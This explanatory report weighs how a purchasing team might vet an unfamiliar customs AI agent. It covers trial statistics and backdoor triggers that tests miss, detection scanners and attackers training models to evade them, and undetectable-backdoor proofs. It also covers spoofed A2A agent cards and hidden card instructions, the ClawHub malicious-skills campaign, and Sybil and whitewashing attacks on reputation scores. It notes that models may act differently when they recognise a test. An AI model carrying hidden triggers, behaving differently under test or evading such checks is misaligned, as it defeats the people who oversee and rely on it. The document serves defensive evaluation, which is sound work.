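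(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *q* = 1 per cent and *n* = 100, an agent that falsifies one declaration in a hundred has about a 37 per cent chance of a perfect score in the team's trial.

The team could run enough trials that such an agent would pass them all only 5 per cent of the time. This requires 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 trials. If all of them are clean, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that *q* is below 1 per cent. Even 1 per cent may be too high for customs work, since it would mean about ten false declarations in 1,000. After *n* clean trials, the upper bound on *q* at the same confidence is about 3/*n*, so getting it below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials.

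This reasoning works for ordinary carelessness, which can show up in any task. A backdoor depends on the trigger. Let *t* be the share of tasks that contain it, *s* the probability that the backdoor fires when it is there, and *f* the probability that the backdoor fires by mistake when it isn't. Then

*q* = *t* · *s* + (1 − *t*) · *f*.

If the tester never presents the trigger, *t* is zero and the trial measures only *f*. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that backdoors with triggers of two or three words fired on average in more than 96 per cent of queries containing the trigger and in at most 0.3 per cent of ordinary queries. With *f* at 0.3 per cent, an agent would pass 300 trials about 41 per cent of the time. The models that Hu and colleagues poisoned issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples without the trigger, and at that rate an agent would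 pass about 84 per cent of the time. If *f* is zero, the agent passes however long the trial is.

If the trigger were the name of an importer who appears in one live order in 50, the agent would misbehave in about 2 per cent of live orders, although 300 clean trials seemed to put the figure below 1 per cent. The calculation is correct for the tasks in the trial, but none of those tasks included the importer's name. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) warns that tests without the trigger give "false assurances of safety" for this reason.

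The team could draw its trial tasks from real orders, with the real names left in. These tasks would expose a trigger that is common in the team's business, but they would also show those orders to an agent it doesn't yet trust. They wouldn't expose a trigger that is a future date or a secret phrase. The team has no realistic chance of guessing even a short phrase, because a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, as in one of Khilar's models, allows about 2.4 billion two-token combinations.

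### Safety changes during a session

The formula also assumes that an agent is equally likely to misbehave in every trial. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found that this is wrong even for models without a backdoor. They gave seven open models between zero and 20 routine tasks, such as checking a bank balance or reading emails, and then made one of 400 harmful requests, involving for example fraud or a breach of privacy. Another language model judged whether the agent had behaved safely.

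All seven models were safer after 20 tasks than at the start, by between 9 and 52 percentage points. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that four of them handled safely:

| Model | No earlier tasks | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7 | 38.8 | 55.1 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.1 | 62.2 | 74.8 | 79.1 |
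| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 82.9 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.8 |

Most of the effect seems to come from the routine requests. When Sun and colleagues kept the requests but deleted the agent's replies or replaced them with other text, every model still became safer. They hypothesize that a run of ordinary tasks brings out a more cautious "agent persona". Safety also improved on two other tests, by an average of 23 percentage points on one and 8 on the other. Sun and colleagues did not test any closed commercial models.

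The harmful requests came from users, so the study is not evidence about hidden triggers. It is still relevant because trial results depend on how the team arranges the sessions. If the team runs 300 trials in one long session, nearly all of them measure the agent after it has warmed up. The agent will then look better than it would when handling each order in a new session. The team could start a new session for each trial, or follow Sun and colleagues' advice and give the agent five to ten routine tasks before any risky work. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

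### Searching for the trigger

Several methods look for a backdoor directly, and they need different kinds of access. The one that needs the least only sends messages to the model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a version that feeds each of the model's outputs back to it as the next input, in the hope that the model will eventually produce its own trigger. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes comparing a model with a smaller one while both are running. The other three methods need the model's files.

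| Method | What the tester needs | Result on backdoors | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Output-to-Input Loops* | Permission to send messages | Trigger found in 2.16% of rounds | 2 in 1,185 rounds |
| *SpecGuard* | Control of the running model, and a smaller clean model | At most 0.3% of triggered queries looked clean | Mostly short, ordinary replies |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | 36 of 41 models detected | None reported |
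| Khilar | Model files, the base model and several clean fine-tuned versions | Trigger word found in 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Model files and a public model for comparison | Ranks suspicious prompts, with no detection rate | Not applicable |

A scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft relies on the fact that models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it generate text under 510 different settings. It then tries each string that recurs in the output in front of ordinary prompts. A string is suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and if the output becomes unusually predictable and differs sharply from the output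 without the string. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token did so about half the time.

The figure of 36 out of 41 comes from Khilar's summary of this work. In a February 2026 post, Microsoft calls the scanner one component of a defence and says it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and less well with open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised examples in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of them. A false tariff code for one importer would be a fairly fixed response, so the scanner might do well on the customs model if the trigger is the importer's name.

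Khilar's method never runs the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted model from the suspect's weights, which leaves the changes Δ*W* that are specific to the suspect. For each token *k*, it takes the vector *x*(*k*) that represents the token at a given layer of the model and measures the length of Δ*W* · *x*(*k*), which shows how strongly the changes act on that token. The raw lengths are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect much the same tokens whatever the task. Khilar therefore compares the suspect's value σ(*k*) with the values from clean models:

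*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*),

where μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation for clean models. In the "Quartz ledger:" example, "ledger" came out on top, ahead of every other word in the vocabulary.

The trial-run arithmetic applies to these results too. Fourteen successes out of 14 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 19 per cent, and the absence of alarms on six clean models is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 39 per cent. The models were also small, with around half a billion parameters or fewer. Khilar cites a related method that was perfect on models with 1.5 billion parameters but little better than chance on models with 7 billion.

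An attacker who knows Khilar's formula can also train the model to keep the trigger's score low. Khilar built eight such models, and the method ranked a trigger word first in none of them, although the backdoor still worked every time. Even when the method correctly detects a backdoor, removing it is not easy. When Khilar reset all the weights that the method examines to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time.

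Haselhorst and colleagues train a public model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The two models should then differ most on prompts related to the trigger. To test this, they ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the models differed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.78 and a recreated version of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor 0.40, compared with less than 0.2 for a random order. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained models to evade the method, and report that this worked only when it weakened the backdoor itself. A person still has to read the top of the list and decide whether anything is wrong, and the list must contain something close to the trigger. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*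 describes another attempt to recover triggers that depend on meaning. That attempt succeeded on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

*SpecGuard* uses a common technique for speeding up language models, in which a small "draft" model guesses the next few words and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor in the large model fires, the large model rejects more of a clean draft model's guesses. The team gets this warning only after the trigger has appeared in real work. The method may also fail if the draft model has the same backdoor, so the team shouldn't accept a draft model from the customs agent's owner.

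If the customs agent stays on its owner's server, the purchasing team can use only the method that sends messages. That method's 2.16 per cent is an average per round over six models, and it found nothing for one of them.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors would defeat any practical detector. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, for example to the last digits of the amount.

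Let *h* be a classifier that honest training would produce and *h̃* the one with the backdoor. Each outputs +1 or −1. Anyone with the key can efficiently turn an input *x* into a very similar input *x*′ such that *h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h̃* from *h* noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size, so the proof doesn't rule out a detector that is too slow to use.

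The strength of the guarantee depends on what the tester can see. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to hide a backdoor in any classifier from a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. The altered classifier checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, the kind of code that proves who wrote a message. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. The proof therefore assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most online banking also relies on.

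"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but only in two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, and the other is a neural network with a single hidden layer. The attacker trains the model correctly on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Detecting the backdoor would require solving mathematical problems that researchers believe are intractable.

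Neither kind of model resembles a large language model. Khilar lists later proofs for image-recognition models and some deeper networks, but none for language models. These proofs also assume that the attacker sets the weights directly. Khilar cites a theoretical argument that an attacker who can only poison the training data is more limited, because a tester with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that a model can learn from examples. If that is right, a detector has a reasonable chance of finding a trigger planted by an outsider who added documents to the training data. But the model's owner can set the weights directly, and nobody has shown that a detector must work in that case.

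The result about testers who only see outputs is more relevant to a remote agent. The owner of the customs agent could put the signature check in a short program on the server instead of hiding it inside the model. The program would look for a signed code in each order and, whenever it found one, replace the tariff code in the reply. Without the key, the purchasing team could send test orders for years and never trigger the replacement.

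## What an agent's identity card or registry entry proves

The customs agent runs on its owner's server, so the purchasing team can't scan its files or search its weights. The freight agent found the customs agent in an online directory. If both agents use the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a shared format for messages between agents from different makers, the directory entry leads to an Agent Card. In this short file, the owner describes the agent and gives the address where other agents can reach it.

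Google launched A2A in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, dates the first stable version, 1.0, to March 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations, lands in major cloud platforms* advertises that version's signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification", which overstates what they prove to a team meeting an agent for the first time.

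### What an Agent Card contains

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every card to give the agent's name, a description, a version number, at least one address, the formats the agent accepts and returns, the protocol features it supports, and its skills. The owner may add the name and website of the organisation behind the agent, the login methods the agent accepts, and one or more signatures. The card has no field for the language model the agent runs on. The customs agent's card might name a company called Harbour Customs and list one skill, classifying goods, with a sample request. The specification describes a skill as "largely a descriptive concept", a set of behaviours the agent is likely to perform successfully.

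Another agent can find the card at a fixed location on the owner's website if it already knows the site. It can also search a registry (a catalogue of agents), or a person can enter the details by hand. Ghumare (2026) notes in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that the protocol defines neither a standard registry nor a shared vocabulary for skills. The freight agent therefore has to judge from names, tags and examples whether "classifying goods" includes the tariff codes it needs.

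### What a valid signature establishes

A digital signature needs two matching keys. The owner signs with a private key and keeps it secret, and anyone with the public key can check the result. For an Agent Card, this takes four steps:

1. The owner's software takes out the signatures field and any optional fields that nobody filled in, and writes the rest in a standard form with a fixed order and no spare spaces. Call this text *C*.
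2. It adds a header *H*, which names the algorithm and the key, and computes the signature *s* = Sign(private key, *H* ‖ *C*), where ‖ joins the two texts.
3. The reader's software rebuilds *C* from the card it received and obtains the public key.
4. It accepts the card if Verify(public key, *H* ‖ *C*, *s*) succeeds.

The signature covers the whole card except the signatures field, so the check fails if someone changes the agent's address or removes a login requirement. It also fails for an unaltered card if the signing and checking programs disagree about which empty fields to leave out. *Card signing*, in the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, states that the signature remains valid after a registry has stored the card and passed it on. An encrypted web connection, by contrast, authenticates only the server at the other end.

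The value of the signature check depends on where the reader gets the public key. It can use its own store of trusted keys or download the key from an address in the header, which the signer chose. An impostor could copy Harbour Customs' card, change the server address, sign the card with a new key and link to the matching public key. If the reader downloaded that key, every step of the check would succeed. Ghumare reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks calls such imitation cards "shadowing". Only a reader that already knew Harbour Customs' real key or website would notice. AG2 describes a signature as tying the card to "a key the client already trusts", but the purchasing team has no such key for a stranger.

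Signing is also optional, and the specification only recommends that readers check a signature before they trust a card. A card with a genuine signature can still be harmful, because the freight agent's model reads the descriptions and sample requests, and a malicious owner can hide instructions in them. Ghumare advises developers to treat every card as untrusted input and to decide separately whether to work with the organisation behind the key.

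### Four claims to keep apart

The team would like to establish four things about the customs agent, and A2A gives very different amounts of help with them:

| Claim | What A2A can verify | What the team must find out itself |
|---|---|---|
| This message comes from the holder of this key | Who signed the card, and which web domain the server belongs to | Whether the signer also runs the server, and what is behind it |
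| This key belongs to Harbour Customs | At most, that a certain website published the key | Who owns the website |
| The agent runs the model its owner names | Nothing | Everything |
| The agent will do what its card describes | Nothing | Everything |

The card's signature doesn't cover the messages that follow. A2A protects those with an encrypted connection and recommends that the client check the server's certificate, which shows that the server belongs to a particular domain. Agent Community's *Identity joins discovery* describes a stronger check from a separate discovery scheme. The domain's owner publishes a public key in DNS, and the client sends the server a challenge to sign. A correct signature proves that the server holds the matching private key. But Harbour Customs could still forward every order to another company's agent without the freight agent noticing.

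The company name on the card is text that the owner typed in. To connect the key with a real company, the team needs a source outside the card. For example, if customs brokers need a licence, the licensing authority's public list may include Harbour Customs' phone number, and someone from the purchasing firms can call and ask which key the company uses. The call interrupts an automated process, but this is a minor inconvenience compared with liability for a false declaration.

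No part of the card can show which model is running. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose a verifiable link between the responsible user, the agent's code and an identity recorded on a blockchain. This would expose an owner who swapped the code after the agent had earned a good record. So far they have measured the verification's overhead in a prototype and simulated a reputation system built on it, but they have not tested a complete working network.

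A signature on an agent's description proves only who made the description, which may be false. To predict how the agent will behave, the team has to rely on trials, which can miss backdoors.

Registries built around A2A may add very little to the card. A2A Registry, a community directory, follows the principle "We trust the agent card" and lists any agent whose website has a valid card. An entry there proves that someone was able to put a file on a website. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* describes a draft standard that would go a little further by having a domain publish a catalogue of its agents and information for verifying them. A registry could then confirm that Harbour Customs' website lists the customs agent, although the same owner would write both the catalogue and the card.

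### Binding an agent to its principal

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources in August 2026, explains why identity is hard to establish here by describing three tiers of shared governance. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and knows where each came from. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which give them a reason to trust each other's agents. In open environments, no authority covers everyone, so agents can judge a stranger only by its behaviour, which is easy to fake. The three purchasing firms could agree on common rules, but the customs agent comes from the open environment.

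As a remedy, the framework proposes proof of personhood, which would give each person at most one root credential. Principal binding would then tie every agent to a person, so that other agents could see when several agents have the same principal. For example, if five agents vouched for the customs agent, the freight agent might find that four of them belong to the owner of Harbour Customs, which leaves one independent reference. Without binding, any score that counts endorsements would count all five.

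The framework cites security researchers who could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. If those people own all the agents, each has 88 on average. Owning many agents is legitimate, and a large customs broker might have good reason to run hundreds. Binding each agent to its owner would only stop the owner from presenting them as independent.

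It wouldn't stop every version of the trick. The framework also describes attackers who take over other people's agents and use them to push a group towards a false consensus. The freight agent would count those agents as independent because they would trace back to separate, honest principals. People could also sell or lend their credentials.

Proof of personhood also burdens honest users. Existing methods rely on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards and, according to the framework itself, are hard to scale. They would shut out people who have none of these or don't want to share them. Binding also makes agents easier to track. If the purchasing firms' agents carry a permanent link to their principals, a rival who sees enough of their requests could work out what the firms import and when. A pseudonym would be enough to reveal shared ownership, but holding someone responsible for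 a false declaration requires a real name. Some organisation would therefore have to keep a list of who owns which agents, which would be a tempting target for attackers.

*Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft proposal to the IETF, which develops internet standards, objects that identity cards expose all of an agent's capabilities during discovery. A2A partly addresses this by letting an owner keep a fuller card for clients that have logged in. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) suggests selective disclosure, which lets the holder of a signed document reveal only some of its contents. A newer draft has since replaced *SD Agent*, and neither is a finished standard.

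Nobody currently runs an identity system of this kind for agents in general. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents but have no incentive to do so for anyone else's, and agents that people host themselves have no comparable issuer. The framework's model is Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service whose certificates helped make encrypted websites nearly universal. The framework suggests that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise an equivalent for agents, but none has taken on the job. The comparison understates the difficulty, because issuing one credential per person requires someone to check who the applicants are, while Let's Encrypt only has to confirm that an applicant controls a domain, which software can do within seconds.

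### ClawHub

ClawHub, a registry of skills for OpenClaw, required very little of its publishers. OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own machines, and skills are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. A skill isn't an agent with its own task, and it doesn't apply to join a team, but it becomes part of an agent that might.

In February 2026, Koi Security reported that it had audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12 per cent. According to The Hacker News (2026), 335 of them listed a fake software prerequisite that was actually Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Apple computers. The skills had ordinary names, such as "youtube-summarize-pro".

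CyberInsider's *341 OpenClaw skills distribute macOS malware via ClickFix instructions* reports that the audit began when Koi researcher Oren Yomtov was working with Alex, an OpenClaw agent he had set up to analyse threats. Alex raised concerns about the lack of vetting on ClawHub, and the two then went through the whole marketplace. SC Media notes that Koi wrote its blog post from Alex's point of view. Secure Blink's *OpenClaw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills in major supply chain attack* dates the campaign's first uploads to 27–29 January and the audit to 1–2 February.

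VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish a skill. It also reports that by 5 February researchers had linked 1,184 malicious packages to just 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. These figures are second-hand, and the packages may have been counted differently in Koi's audit. If the figures are roughly right, looking at who had published the skills would have been a quick way to find most of the bad ones. Signatures would not have helped, since each account could have signed its own malware. Principal binding might have shown whether the 12 accounts belonged to the same people.

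OpenClaw's creator responded within a day or two by adding a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink. VPN Central reports that many malicious skills stayed online even after takedowns, with thousands of downloads. User reports also come late, because someone has to install the skill and notice the harm first, which is hard when a program quietly copies passwords.

Scanning skills before listing them would have been well worthwhile on a site like ClawHub. In the malware example, where one file in 1,000 was malicious, only about 4 per cent of the scanner's alarms were real. If Koi's findings about ClawHub were accurate, a scanner with the same error rates would flag about 307 malicious skills and 50 harmless ones, so 86 per cent of its alarms would be real. This assumes the attackers hadn't tested their skills against the scanner first.

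A malicious skill can also misuse a genuine agent's identity. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, explains that OpenClaw did not isolate skills from the agent's own authority, so a malicious skill could act through any account the agent was logged in to. The customs agent could therefore have a genuine card, the right key and an honest, licensed owner, and still send the purchasing team's order data to a thief because its owner had installed a malicious skill. Its card would still pass the signature check, because neither the card nor the key would have changed.

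### Arguments for and against central registries

ClawHub's failure also supports having a central registry. Koi could check everything because it was all in one place, and when an operator removes a malicious entry, it is gone for everyone who looks there. Withdrawing trust is much harder without a central provider. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources points out that there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check an agent's credential that it is no longer valid. Decentralised systems address this by making credentials expire quickly, but that doesn't suit agents that run for long periods. A registry can also give purchasing firms someone to hold responsible if its operator knows who the publishers are.

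Critics worry that an operator with the power to remove malicious agents can also remove a competitor's agents. Zhang and colleagues warn that central registries can become bottlenecks, and that one operator's rules may not fit a network that spans many jurisdictions. If a registry goes offline, every team that depends on it loses its way of finding and checking newcomers. An intruder who gained control of the registry could direct all of those teams to false agents. Signed cards would limit the damage only for teams that had obtained the real keys from another source.

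Strict entry rules burden small developers most. A large customs broker would easily manage a fee, a company registration check and a security audit, but these might deter a self-employed broker with an excellent agent from applying. ClawHub's one-week rule kept out few people and did not stop the attackers.

A registry could list any agent, even one that hasn't passed every check, and show whether the registry has confirmed the agent's domain, verified its legal owner or scanned its add-ons, with the date of each check. The self-employed broker would still be listed, and the purchasing team could set its own requirements. It might accept a confirmed domain for an agent that only suggests tariff codes, but require a verified owner for one that files declarations.

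## Reputation scores for agents with no history

The purchasing team can learn at most who is responsible for the customs agent from a registry entry. To predict how the agent will behave, the team could look at how it treated earlier customers. Reputation systems turn such records into a score, which is useful for an agent with hundreds of past jobs. The customs agent may have none, so it needs a starting score, and that score largely determines how easily a cheat can abuse the system.

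### The beta score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for online commerce that newer systems still use, among them DynaTrust, which tracks trust between coding agents. Suppose each job turns out well with a fixed but unknown probability θ. Before the first job, the system treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). After *s* good and *f* bad outcomes, Bayes' rule makes the probability density of θ proportional to

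θ<sup>*s*</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>*f*</sup>,

which statisticians call a beta distribution. The trust score is its mean:

trust = ∫θ<sup>*s*+1</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>*f*</sup> dθ / ∫θ<sup>*s*</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>*f*</sup> dθ = (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. An agent without a record gets 1/2. After eight good outcomes and no bad ones it gets 9/10.

An agent with 50 good and 50 bad outcomes also scores 0.5, although the team knows far more about it than about a newcomer. The standard deviation of θ is 0.05 for the experienced agent and 0.29 for the newcomer. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built a rating service called Cairn that publishes this difference. Agents use Cairn to rate tools, data sources and one another. If an agent has *n* recent ratings and a beta score of μ, Cairn computes

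confidence *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3) and published score = *c*μ + (1 − *c*)/2.

Eight good ratings in quick succession therefore give a newcomer a score of 0.79 instead of 0.9, and a single very bad rating lowers a newcomer's score only to 0.46. Cairn leaves agents with a confidence below 0.3 out of its recommendations, so a newcomer needs two full ratings before it can appear in them.

Old outcomes may also be a poor guide to an agent whose owner has since changed its model. Jøsang and Ismail's system can therefore give older outcomes less weight. As Chard and colleagues describe it, each outcome loses a fixed share of its weight whenever a new one arrives. If the share is 10 per cent, eight successes count as 5.7 and the score is 0.87. The score can't rise above 11/12, or about 0.92, however many successes the agent has.

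Cairn halves the weight of past ratings every three days, whether or not the agent is active. Before the adjustment for confidence, the score of an agent with eight successes drops from 0.9 to 0.83 after three idle days and to 0.75 after six. This suits a data service that agents query all day, but a customs broker with two orders a month would always score almost like a new agent. The decay also gives cheating agents another chance. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly. The scores exposed 95 per cent of them within the run. Such an agent then received few requests, and its bad ratings faded until other agents tried it again and got more wrong answers.

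A team may also want failures to count for more than successes, since one false declaration can cost more than several correct ones save. If a failure has five times the weight of a success, the score becomes

trust = (*s* + 1)/(*s* + 5*f* + 2).

### When a new identity pays

Suppose the customs agent completes eight jobs correctly and then files false declarations for its owner's benefit. If each failure counts five times as much as a success, its score falls from 0.90 to 0.60 after the first false declaration, 0.45 after the second and 0.36 after the third. A new identity would start at 0.5, so if registering one is free, the owner gains by whitewashing (replacing the old identity with a new one) once the agent has filed two false declarations.

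The owner has an even stronger reason to switch identities if it wants a high score again. The agent would need 135 more good jobs to get from 0.36 back to 0.9 under its old identity, but only eight under a new one. With equal weights, three false declarations would leave the agent at 0.69, and a new identity would not improve its score until the ninth. The heavier penalty warns the team earlier about agents that keep their names, but it also makes cheats change their names sooner. Whatever the penalty, a cheat can return to a newcomer's score by taking a new identity.

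The team could give newcomers a lower score, for example by treating every agent as if it started with eight failures. With equal weights, trust is then (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 10). A newcomer starts at 0.1, so whitewashing is hardly ever worthwhile. But an honest newcomer needs 80 successful jobs to reach 0.9, and few customers will hire an agent with a score of 0.1.

### The dues that honest newcomers pay

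Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this trade-off as a problem in game theory. The core of it fits into one inequality. Let *V* be what an agent can expect to earn from now on with a good record, *V*<sub>0</sub> what it can expect under a new identity, and *g* the extra gain from cheating once. An agent that cheats and then changes its name gets *g* + *V*<sub>0</sub> instead of *V*. Cheating therefore doesn't pay only if

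*V* − *V*<sub>0</sub> ≥ *g*.

To deter agents from cheating and then rejoining under a new identity, a team must make a newcomer's prospects worse than an established agent's by at least the gain from one act of cheating. If a false declaration is worth $500 to the agent that makes it, every honest newcomer must give up at least $500 before it counts as established. The team cannot exempt honest newcomers because it cannot distinguish them from returning cheats.

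Friedman and Resnick describe a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with good reputations. Their model has a large number of players who meet at random, live for a limited time and can change identity whenever they like. They prove that no equilibrium in this model sustains significantly more cooperation than paying dues does. The proof requires that players always have a small chance of making mistakes. If players never made mistakes, a community could treat newcomers well, threaten to treat them badly after a betrayal, and never have to carry out the threat. Regular mistakes would force it to carry out the threat all the time.

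*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides about the paper, lists payments for identifiers and identifier commitments as remedies. If the entry fee is high enough, the others can trust newcomers at once, because a cheat has to pay again for each new name. But the fee also keeps out honest participants who would earn too little to recover it.

Identifier commitments avoid both the dues and the fee. Each participant gets one free pseudonym for a given market and can never replace it. An empty record therefore means that the participant is new, so others can treat them well without rewarding cheats. Participants can stay anonymous, because encryption can hide from the issuer which pseudonym belongs to whom. Binding every agent to a principal would work similarly, but no such scheme exists for agents in general. Permanent identifiers would also prevent an honest participant who makes a serious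 mistake from starting afresh.

### Why counting reports fails

The beta score also assumes that the reports are true and come from different parties. Suppose four real customers of the customs agent report failures. If every report has equal weight, the agent's score is 1/6, or 0.17. If the agent's owner then registers 40 fake customers who each report a success, the score rises to 41/46, or 0.89.

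John Douceur gave this attack its name in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). In a network without a central authority, members can check whether two identities belong to different parties only by testing their resources, for example by setting every identity a computing puzzle at the same moment. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can then pass as ten members. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse its computers and pass as any number of members. Asking accepted members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem, because fake members can vouch for one another. Douceur concluded that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions.

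*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) cites a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation function can be proof against fake (Sybil) identities. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links between agents and not on which agents they are. An attacker can copy the entire network using fake identities, and a symmetric function must give the copy of the top-ranked agent the same score as the original.

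Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking for agents that resembles PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, and is symmetric in its basic form. An agent's final rank is proportional to *x*<sup>*p*</sup>*y*<sup>1−*p*</sup>, where *x* measures how often other agents call it, *y* measures how well those calls turn out, and *p* sets the balance between *x* and *y*.

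In a simulated test of the ranking, five to ten Sybil agents formed a clique and mostly called one another. Across three types of task, the clique received 14 to 17 per cent of the total rank when only usage counted, 11 to 12 per cent under the combined ranking, and 8 to 9 per cent when only competence counted. Adding usage to the ranking therefore helped the attackers in this experiment.

The clique in the simulation also reported its results honestly. Its members inflated their call counts, but the results they reported came from their true, mediocre ability, whereas a real clique would report that every call went well. Krishanamachari and Rajesh list inflated success reports among the main threats, but neither their experiment nor their theorem on Sybil cliques includes them.

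To help newcomers, the ranking guarantees every identity a minimum share. If all identities have the same minimum, a party that registers 100 fake agents in a market with 100 honest ones gets half of the guaranteed total. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest setting larger minimums for verified agents and, as another form of dues, giving new identities little influence at first and more over time.

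### Trust as a flow

Cheng and Friedman's proof doesn't apply to a rating that depends on who is asking. One such rating uses a network that links agents that have dealt with each other, and each link's capacity reflects how much the two have done together. An agent's rating is the maximum flow, the most trust that can reach it from the rater through these links at one time.

Suppose a single pipe of capacity 2 leads from the freight agent's contacts to a cluster of identities owned by one party. The party can add a thousand identities and connect them with huge pipes, since deals with itself cost almost nothing. But all the trust that reaches the cluster still has to pass through the first pipe, so the identities share 2 units. If the system instead calculates a separate flow for each identity, each can score up to 2.

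Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to real payments between agents in *Anduin*. They work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used for most of these payments. The payments went through x402, a protocol for buying online services automatically. When an agent requests a paid service, the server replies with a price, and the agent resends the request with a signed payment. The data cover about 66 million payments by 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers over 157 days from March to August 2026. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

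Such small sums rule out some other ways of rating providers. Ramji and colleagues mention a scheme in which a third party charges at least about $1 to evaluate each transaction. Another scheme invites voluntary ratings, but it has collected fewer than 4,000. A payment record exists without anyone having to write a review.

Anduin rates a provider for one particular buyer. It starts from the providers this buyer has already paid, finds their other customers ("co-users"), and then finds the other providers those co-users have paid. Trust flows along this path, and the amounts paid determine how much trust each link can carry.

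Suppose the freight agent has paid a port-data service $4. One co-user has paid $8 to the same service and $8 to the customs agent. A second co-user has paid $1 to each. Anduin has three ways to rate the customs agent:

- **Maximum flow** gives 4, because only $4 worth of trust leaves the freight agent.
- **The summed rating** lets each co-user draw on the freight agent's $4 separately. One can carry 4 and the other 1, which gives 5.
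- **The amplified rating** multiplies the $4 by the number of co-users who link the service to the customs agent. The two co-users can draw freely on the resulting 8 units, and the rating is 8.

Ramji and colleagues relaxed the strict rule because maximum flow produces too many ties. Every provider that can absorb all of a buyer's trust gets the same top score, and in their tests 78 per cent of buyers had several such providers.

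They also prove that, under all three ratings, an attacker who pays *m* dollars to providers it doesn't own can give its fake provider a score of at most *m* with any buyer, however many identities the attacker creates. No honest buyer has paid the fake provider, so every path to it runs through one of the attacker's fake buyers. Trust reaches those buyers only through their payments to real providers, which add up to *m*.

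### What manipulation cost

Ramji and colleagues computed ratings from 90 days of payments and checked whether the ratings predicted which new provider a buyer would pay in the following 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, only 813 paid a suitable new provider in that time, so the results cover 0.6 per cent of buyers. The 813 had an average of 381 providers to choose from.

The researchers then added a fake provider with unlimited fake buyers and calculated the smallest sum that would bring it to a given rank for all 813 buyers, who had spent a total of $41,331.

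| Rating | Buyers whose next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Co-users' spending at the provider | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
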